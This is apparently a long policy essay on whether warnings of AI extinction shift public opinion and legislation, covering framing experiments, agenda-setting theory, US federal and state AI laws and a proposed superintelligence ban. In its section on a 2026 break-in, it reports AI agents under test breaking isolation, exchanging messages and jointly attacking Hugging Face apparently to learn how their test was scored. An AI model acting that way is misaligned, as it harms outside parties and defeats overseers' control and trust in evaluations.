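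After the extinction headlines, people rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third study found no such drop. Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

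People gave these ratings in the same survey where they read the headlines, so the ratings can't show whether the effect lasted. They also can't show whether extinction talk distracts lawmakers, who have limited time for hearings and bills. The researchers also asked about policies and a petition, but their article focuses on the ratings.

The tone of a warning also matters. For an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna (the name used to post the results on the Effective Altruism Forum) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

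The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9% of the fearful article's readers. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

The Lightspeed Grants programme paid for the study. Johanna asked readers to treat it with caution because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text may have caused the differences.

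### Priority

People can believe that AI is dangerous and still rank it below other risks. In a January 2019 report by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Americans rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. On average they gave harmful consequences of AI a substantial 45% likelihood, but this tied for the lowest of the 15. Only climate change had a lower rating for impact.

AI has since become far better known, but its rank had not risen much by 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. That figure would give a legislator a poor idea of how many people will vote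 on the issue.

The risk also seems smaller closer to home. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 American adults about AI. Nearly half (48.6%) called it very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% called it that risky for the average American. (The university published these results in July 2026 but collected them in October 2025, so they don't reflect that summer's incidents.)

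That October, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would be most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

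Of the six themes, jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows how the messages compare but not whether any of them works. There was no control group, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade people, and the highest-ranked might persuade no one. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average considerably, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

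The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for mobilising the public to demand regulation. They wanted to find messages that work, so they had reason to report honestly when one failed. But their explanation is less well supported than their result. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, citing terror management theory, which describes how people cope with mortality. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of that theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and the data supported none of them.

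Extinction's low ranking is consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which measured whether headlines raised concern about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues measured how that concern compared with others. For example, a headline could raise someone's worry about extinction from 2 to 2.3 on a scale and still leave it below their worry about jobs, at 4.

### Support for a rule

People seem to support rules on AI more readily than they rank AI as a priority, perhaps because agreeing with a rule in a survey doesn't require giving up anything else. An early experiment found that framing had only small effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence warning of several dangers, including that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no such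 sentence and 59% of those who saw a positive one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

Longer texts can do more. In May 2024 researchers gave about 3,000 Americans either a mock news article of some 400 words on the benefits of AI, a matching article on its risks, or just a short definition. These are the changes compared with the definition alone, on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
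|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The risk article changed people's expectations about four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. It also slightly reduced their trust in science in general.

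The researchers' university paid for the survey. Its main weakness here is that the article covered jobs, surveillance, errors and several other risks together, so nobody can tell how much any catastrophic content contributed. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this filter to the control group, which had no article. The groups may therefore differ in patience as well as in what they read.

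In Johanna's experiment, all three articles on catastrophic risk increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum nonetheless states that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Fear and the belief that regulation would be effective both increased support, roughly as the theory about remedies predicts.

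The most persuasive tone may depend on the policy. The fearful article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. That seems reasonable, because there is less need to stop and wait for safety researchers if they are making good progress.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found in a survey that Americans who knew more about current AI were more likely to want stronger regulation. This is only a correlation, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

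### Action

The clearest evidence on whether framing leads people to act comes from an experiment about jobs, not extinction. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, while a control group read nothing.

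In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that willingness by about 3 points.

Battiston and colleagues also put real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The link came at the end of the survey and led to another website, so some people may just have been tired. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about any poll that asks people what they would do, including the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

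The effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. However, participants had read a politician's statement only once, while a real campaign would repeat its message. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the Province of Bolzano in Italy funded it.

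The evidence from health research has the same gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without it.

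Johanna found that both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people more likely to say they would read about AI risk or start a conversation about it, but the effects were small. Talking also takes less effort than most political action, and the survey measured only intentions.

Catastrophic framing therefore raises people's sense of risk more reliably than it leads them to prioritize the issue or act on it. Research on fear appeals suggests this is because extinction, though severe, feels remote and leaves individuals with little to do. Job losses are easier to imagine, but in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

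### Starting with present harms

All of these studies predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Something that has happened is easier to believe than a forecast, so they may underestimate how seriously people now take the risk.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some later evidence from tests in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they react to each part of a message. Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

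The firm recommends telling the story in this order:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, harm to children and data centres
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face attack as the example
3. Future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humanity by itself
4. Specific measures, such as government testing, incident reports and a kill switch

In the first round, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that future problems no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

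The incident may well have made the difference, but Engagious changed other things too. In the new script, it admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report testing the same material with catastrophe first, so the recommended order is an educated guess. Its summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants or any scores.

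Participants in the first round supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those measures may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. They probably would need to make that case for a ban on superintelligence, because present harms like job losses and damage to children give little reason to ban something that doesn't exist yet.

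People also judged the remedies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A more frightening script would not address these doubts about whether the remedies would work.

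### Dread and fatalism

Campaigners who use frightening messages risk persuading people that nothing can help. This fatalism differs from dread, which may lead people to work hard to prevent a disaster. Climate change offers more evidence on both reactions than AI does.

In 2011 the social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 Berkeley students an article on global warming that began with findings from the IPCC. One version ended with the devastation to come and the other with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the bleak ending increased scepticism about global warming, but the hopeful one did not. Both versions included the same IPCC findings, so an article's ending may affect whether some readers accept the science. However, these students reacted with denial more than fatalism, and the sample was small.

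Fatalism is common. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey, funded by the campaign group Avaaz, of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey can't show whether IPCC reports, news stories or something else convinced them. It also doesn't show that they had given up, because people can say that humanity is doomed and still go to a protest.

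The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises people who communicate about AI to move away from stories of inevitable harm. This fits the theory about remedies, since nobody can prevent something inevitable. A warning can be frightening without being fatalistic if it includes how the harm could be avoided.

The largest test of climate messages suggests that tone matters less than campaigners might hope. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported on eleven short interventions with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message most increased the number of people who said they would share climate information, by 12.1%. Other interventions produced the largest gains in belief (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%). None of the eleven got participants to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

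## How emergency language and incidents bring a warning into legislation

Congress votes on only a small share of the bills its members introduce, so a senator who wants to ban superintelligence needs the attention of a few committee chairs as well as worried voters. The bill has to compete for that attention with taxes, wars and thousands of other bills. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how an issue gets such attention, and American AI policy since 2023 is a fairly good test of both.

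### Two accounts of how an issue gets onto the agenda

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside normal politics. It takes four things:

- a speaker, usually someone with authority
- something whose survival is at stake, such as a state or a species
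- an audience that has to accept the claim
- exceptional measures that the threat would justify

A president who tells the country that terrorists threaten its existence, and then detains suspects without trial, has securitized terrorism if the public accepts the claim. Without that acceptance, the speech is only a "securitizing move". For Buzan and his co-authors, the government need not take an exceptional measure, but the claim must win enough support to make one possible. They generally preferred ordinary politics because emergencies cut debate short.

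John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives more weight to timing. Kingdon interviewed American officials and lobbyists about health and transport policy, and concluded that governments act when they recognise a problem at a time when a proposal is ready and the political will exists. He called such a moment a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. A sudden disaster, or focusing event, can make officials recognise a problem, but Kingdon thought it was rarely enough on its own. After a bridge collapse, a state is more likely to pass an inspection law if an engineer has already drafted one and the new governor has promised to fix the roads.

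If Buzan and his co-authors are right, the effect of an extinction warning depends largely on whether the audience believes the speaker. If Kingdon is right, politicians may ignore the warning for years and then act on it just after an accident or an election, even though the warning hasn't changed.

### The first wave, 2023 to 2025

| Date | What people asked for | What came of it | Does it bind? |
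|---|---|---|---|
| March and May 2023 | A pause, then priority for the risk of extinction, in two open letters | Fifteen American companies promised to test their models, among other things | No |
| October 2023 | Federal oversight of the most powerful models | An executive order made developers report large training runs and safety tests | Yes, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | International work on the most serious dangers | 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration | No |
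| August 2024 | Safety duties and audits for the largest models, in California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed the bill | No |
| September 2025 | Disclosure by the largest developers, in California's SB 53 | The governor signed the bill | Yes, in California |

The announcement of the companies' promises to the White House also mentioned a coming executive order and an intention to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The order followed, but the legislation did not. When Apple joined the other companies a year later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) still called the promises cornerstones of responsible innovation.

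Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Its requirements for companies applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used. Developers had to tell the government about such training runs and share the results of safety tests. Warnings about catastrophe affected the order's definition of dangerous models, which included those that could help amateurs make biological weapons and those that could evade human control through deception.

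President Joe Biden also used emergency law. His executive order on AI required reports under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Another part of the order, on foreigners who rent American computers to train large models, relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. So Biden applied exceptional powers to AI without declaring AI an emergency. Securitization theory doesn't predict this very well, because in the theory the dramatic speech comes before the exceptional powers.

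No AI accident preceded the order either. The nearest thing to a focusing event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed officials what the technology could do. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had added to the president's worries about AI.

Two days after the order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The United States and China both signed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to cooperate on research and meet again, but the declaration did not require companies to do anything.

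SB 1047 would have required much more from developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He vetoed the bill anyway, mainly because it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

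Wiener then introduced SB 53, which left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on release. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

Donald Trump had already revoked the federal order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The evidence about AI had barely changed in the previous week, so Kingdon's account explains the revocation better than any change in beliefs about the danger.

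Trump later partly reversed himself. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily submit new frontier models for government review before release. The consulting firm EY reports that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. Even before the order, some developers had agreed to give the government early access.

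### From a break-in to a bill

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

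The incident was useful to politicians because it had already happened, so nobody could call it science fiction, and because they could quote the agents' messages. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes the message "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By omitting METR's explanation, the release makes the episode sound more like a conspiracy and less like cheating on an exam.

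But most participants in Engagious' message tests that August had never heard of the attack, so it can't by itself explain why voters were unhappy about AI in November. A focusing event can still affect legislation without being famous, since a few dozen politicians can act on something that the public missed.

Several proposals were ready before the attack. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley that would make developers submit the most powerful models for government testing and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

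The findings at the start of that bill, which give the reasons for it, quote the 2023 pause letter and the clause in the 2025 statement on superintelligence that a ban be "not lifted before" scientists and the public agreed. The bill thus used the signers' words to justify a construction ban they had not asked for. According to the official U.S. Senate text, the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

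After the attack, Sanders first addressed the companies. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg in August, telling them to keep their earlier promises to pause. If they didn't act, he wrote, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will". The promises were conditional. OpenAI, for instance, had promised to halt development if its systems became too capable to operate safely and it lacked safeguards. Sanders claimed that AI had now "reached a critical threshold", so he was arguing that the condition had been met, which the companies could dispute without breaking their promises.

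On 3 September Bernie Sanders announced his bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, the same day. Common Dreams reports that the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler also introduced a much milder bill that day, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

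The rest of the autumn produced plenty of activity and few rules:

| Date in 2026 | What people asked for | What came of it by early December | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Federal guidelines on AI agents | A bill in the House | No, and it wouldn't if it passed |
| 16 September | Safeguards within about a year, from Hinton at a private briefing for senators | No federal law | No |
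| 23 September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | A bill in the Senate Commerce Committee | No |
| 29 September | Internal controls and outside auditors at AI companies | Six chief executives signed an accord with Trump | No |
| 3 November | Local limits on data centres | Voters passed 46 of 47 measures | Locally, and only on data centres |

The agreement of 29 September is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the signers as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called the Accord morally binding, NDTV Profit reported at the time, but a company could dismiss its auditor the next day without breaking any law. The Accord resembles the promises of 2023, which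 also included testing by outside experts. Three years later, and after a widely reported attack by AI agents, the federal government was still relying on the companies' promises.

A week before the signing, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also described AI as a race with China that the United States must win. He wanted people to say "superintelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Sanders was using the same word that week for technology he wanted to ban.

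### The speech of 2 December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. A month later Sanders called on Congress to act boldly and at once, and told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency".

Sanders had no power to declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that only the president can do so under the National Emergencies Act, and that no vote followed the speech. A presidential declaration activates special powers that Congress has written into more than a hundred other laws. Sanders instead wanted Congress to pass a bill, which it can do without an emergency. His words "in my view" marked the statement as an opinion, and the Associated Press accurately reported that he thought AI development should be considered an emergency. Headline writers described him as declaring one, and so did his own office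 in its title for the prepared remarks.

Sanders said he was no expert himself and asked senators to listen to people who were. Hindustan Times reports many of the quotations.

Sanders first quoted Hinton's 2023 remark that it is "conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", which claims little more than that this is possible. He then cited Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction within a few decades, though Hinton has also given that figure for a takeover.

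Sanders quoted Bengio as saying that "we're playing with fire" and that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the machines won't turn against people. Here an expert describes an unsolved problem without giving a probability or date. Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* adds a quotation from Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Senators would have learned more from Hubinger's own estimate that the chance of this is more than 10% within a decade.

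The quotation from Amodei is the most awkward for Sanders. It comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that there was ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. (Hindustan Times has "associated evidence", which is probably a transcription error.) The same essay argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was not feasible. Amodei had moved closer to Sanders by December, but the essay is still a strange source for a senator who wants to pause AI. Sanders cited Amodei only as an authority on the danger, which an expert can be without supporting the remedy.

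*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) previewed the speech and listed other people whose warnings Sanders would mention, including Musk, Christiano and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang's recent warning was conditional. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Someone with that view could favour constraints but oppose a ban. Curi's list ends with "more than 1,000 scientists" and a link to *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signers were employees of AI companies who had asked for tools to slow AI down in case it became necessary.

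Sanders also pointed to recent incidents, including outages in banking, air travel, email and a classified communications system. He thought they might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. According to Giella, the administration maintained that they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. An outage that nobody can confidently blame on AI is a poor focusing event, because officials who don't want to act can wait for an investigation.

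Sanders's central claim was more careful than the headlines suggest. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if AI becomes smarter than human beings," there is a "real possibility" that it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. His statement that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future" is harder to support. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, though many researchers have probably moved their estimates earlier since then.

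He conceded that his critics might be right and that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", which is the precautionary principle in everyday language. The hedges were still there on the Senate floor, but they didn't make the remedy any smaller.

### What the bill would define, suspend and punish

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system also meets the first test if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. Biden's order used almost the same phrase about modification, so a revoked rule can still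 supply wording for new ones.

The word "match" makes the ban much wider than its name suggests. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, while Sanders and Casar would ban AI that equals human performance in many kinds of work. They don't specify which humans, or how many domains make a "broad range". Current models already write software, solve mathematics problems and summarise legal documents at least as well as many people. Depending on how strict they are, regulators could decide that companies have already built superintelligence or that they never will. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to determine when improvements across enough capabilities become unacceptable.

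Casar also pointed to the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. If any deception counted, the ban could cover existing models too. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

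The pause on "advanced" AI would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving the department unfinished or end it quickly by approving weak rules, depending on their view of AI.

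People who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though the harm the ban is meant to prevent might already have happened by then.

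This is a complete rule in Crawford and Ostrom's terms. Sanders has supplied nearly everything that the experts left out of their warnings. He also removed the 2025 statement's condition for lifting a ban. His March bill had quoted that condition, but the September ban is permanent.

### Whether the audience has accepted the claim

Sanders's speech has nearly every element in the theory of securitization. He is a senator with a national following, and he spoke about the survival of the human race and proposed severe measures. The speech lacks one important element, a call to bypass normal procedure, because he asked for an ordinary law that would go through committees, votes and a presidential signature. Critics of emergency powers would have a better case against the legal basis of Biden's order, which few people outside Washington ever discussed.

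Whether the audience accepted his claim depends partly on who the audience is, and Buzan and his co-authors are often criticised for being vague about this. Congress had not accepted it by early December. The bill hadn't moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September, and the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas might become law. Lawmakers were considering federal safety standards, incident reports, independent evaluation and kill switches, but hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

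Some people who share Sanders's fears also declined to endorse the ban. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

The public had accepted more of the claim. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% thought that AI was developing too fast. Neither result shows support for prison sentences or a permanent ban. Even with much of the public believing in the threat, Sanders needs majorities in both chambers and Trump's signature to pass a law, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

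So the speech was a securitizing move whose audience has accepted some of the threat but not yet the measures. It may still succeed as ordinary politics. Gioino treats it as a preview of January, when Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill and is set to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. As chair, he could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the bill would probably return to the Commerce Committee, where someone else decides whether it gets a vote. Curi reports that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals. A new advocacy group called Irreplaceable has also begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

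### Other explanations

Experts' warnings of extinction were one cause of the eventual political response, but other causes explain at least as much of it.

Catastrophic framing clearly affected what some people proposed, since concern about electricity bills would not lead anyone to write a permanent ban on superintelligence. But the framing was there throughout, so it can't explain why politicians acted when they did. Before the July attack, Sanders had already written in a Guardian opinion piece, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, though he put it after a list of other worries, starting with the economy. In December 2025 he asked how people without jobs would feed their families, in remarks on AI covered by the Independent. He began a Senate speech two months later, *Artificial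 Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), by calling AI and robotics the most profound technological revolution in history, and he made human survival his main theme only later.

The attack on Hugging Face helps explain the change. Sanders announced his bill about seven weeks after the attack and eight days after METR published the details. Gottheimer and Lawler named their bill after rogue AI. But an attack by AI agents is a better argument for incident reports and kill switches than for banning a machine that doesn't exist yet. The attack also can't explain Hawley's bill or Trump's June order, which came earlier.

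Data centres are the issue most likely to have moved voters. Giella reports that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and the local measures that voters passed in November are the clearest restrictions to come out of the second wave. Sanders called those results an "unmistakable message", but it is unclear what voters meant by them. People vote against data centres because of power prices, water, noise or the view, and someone who dislikes the noise may be happy for the next county to have the building. If enough counties refuse, companies will have less computing power and AI may advance more slowly, in which case neighbours' complaints would have restrained AI more than the extinction statement did.

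Even the White House (2026) legislative framework, proposed in March, mostly addresses grievances of this kind. According to the Associated Press's summary, which doesn't mention loss of control, Trump wanted Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI.

Party competition explains the revocation of Biden's order and much of what will get a hearing in January, but not everything. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it. Hawley and Lawler are Republicans, and Sanders has allied with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, over data centres. The Associated Press also traces some of December's urgency to congressional hearings about security concerns at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren used the hearings to argue that the company's chief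 executive could not be trusted to police himself, an argument that didn't depend on expert predictions of human extinction.

Two waves in one country are too few to separate these causes cleanly. SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a controlled comparison, since they had the same sponsor, the same governor and much the same warning behind them. Both contain definitions of mass casualties. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which imposed heavy duties, but SB 53 passed with lighter ones. An expert group he appointed after the veto also reported before SB 53 passed, so the duties were not the only difference. The comparison suggests that catastrophic framing can get a subject onto the agenda and into a law's definitions, but that whether the law passes depends largely on how heavy its duties are.

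### What the states enacted

California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI, and none bans superintelligence or pauses anything.

SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. A company can comply with a rather weak plan if it publishes the plan and follows it.

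The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text closer to California's law, replacing the release rule with disclosure requirements. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits as well as disclosure.

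Auditors in Illinois and under the White House Accord might do nearly the same work, but only the Illinois audits are required by law. Sanders wants to go much further and forbid companies to build certain systems, whereas the states allow those systems and require information about the risks. A published safety plan will do little to reassure someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but someone who is unsure could reasonably want the information before any ban. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that the state laws were putting pressure on Congress to act.

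Disclosure also depends on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. California legislators wrote the definition in 2025, before they had such an attack to consider, and they could now amend it without waiting for Congress.

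## Whether the companies that warn gain from their warnings

A company that may have to report its own accidents has good reason to care how a law defines an accident. Executives at several of the companies covered by these state laws have also given some of the loudest warnings about AI, and critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. They make three charges:

- Warnings advertise the product, because anything that could end civilisation must be powerful.
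- Warnings about the future draw lawmakers away from the harm AI does now.
- Warnings lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

The second and third charges attribute different goals to companies. A company trying to avoid rules would want lawmakers to focus on other issues, while one trying to burden its rivals would want new rules. Some companies may have both goals, but evidence for one charge doesn't prove the other.

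### Bootleggers and Baptists

All three charges could be true even if every warning were sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how in a 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists sincerely supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists, and the two groups never had to meet.

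The two groups wanted different things from the law, though. Bootleggers needed a ban on selling alcohol in shops, but a ban that stopped people drinking would have ruined them. A commercial interest is therefore easier to find in the details of a rule than in a general call for regulation.

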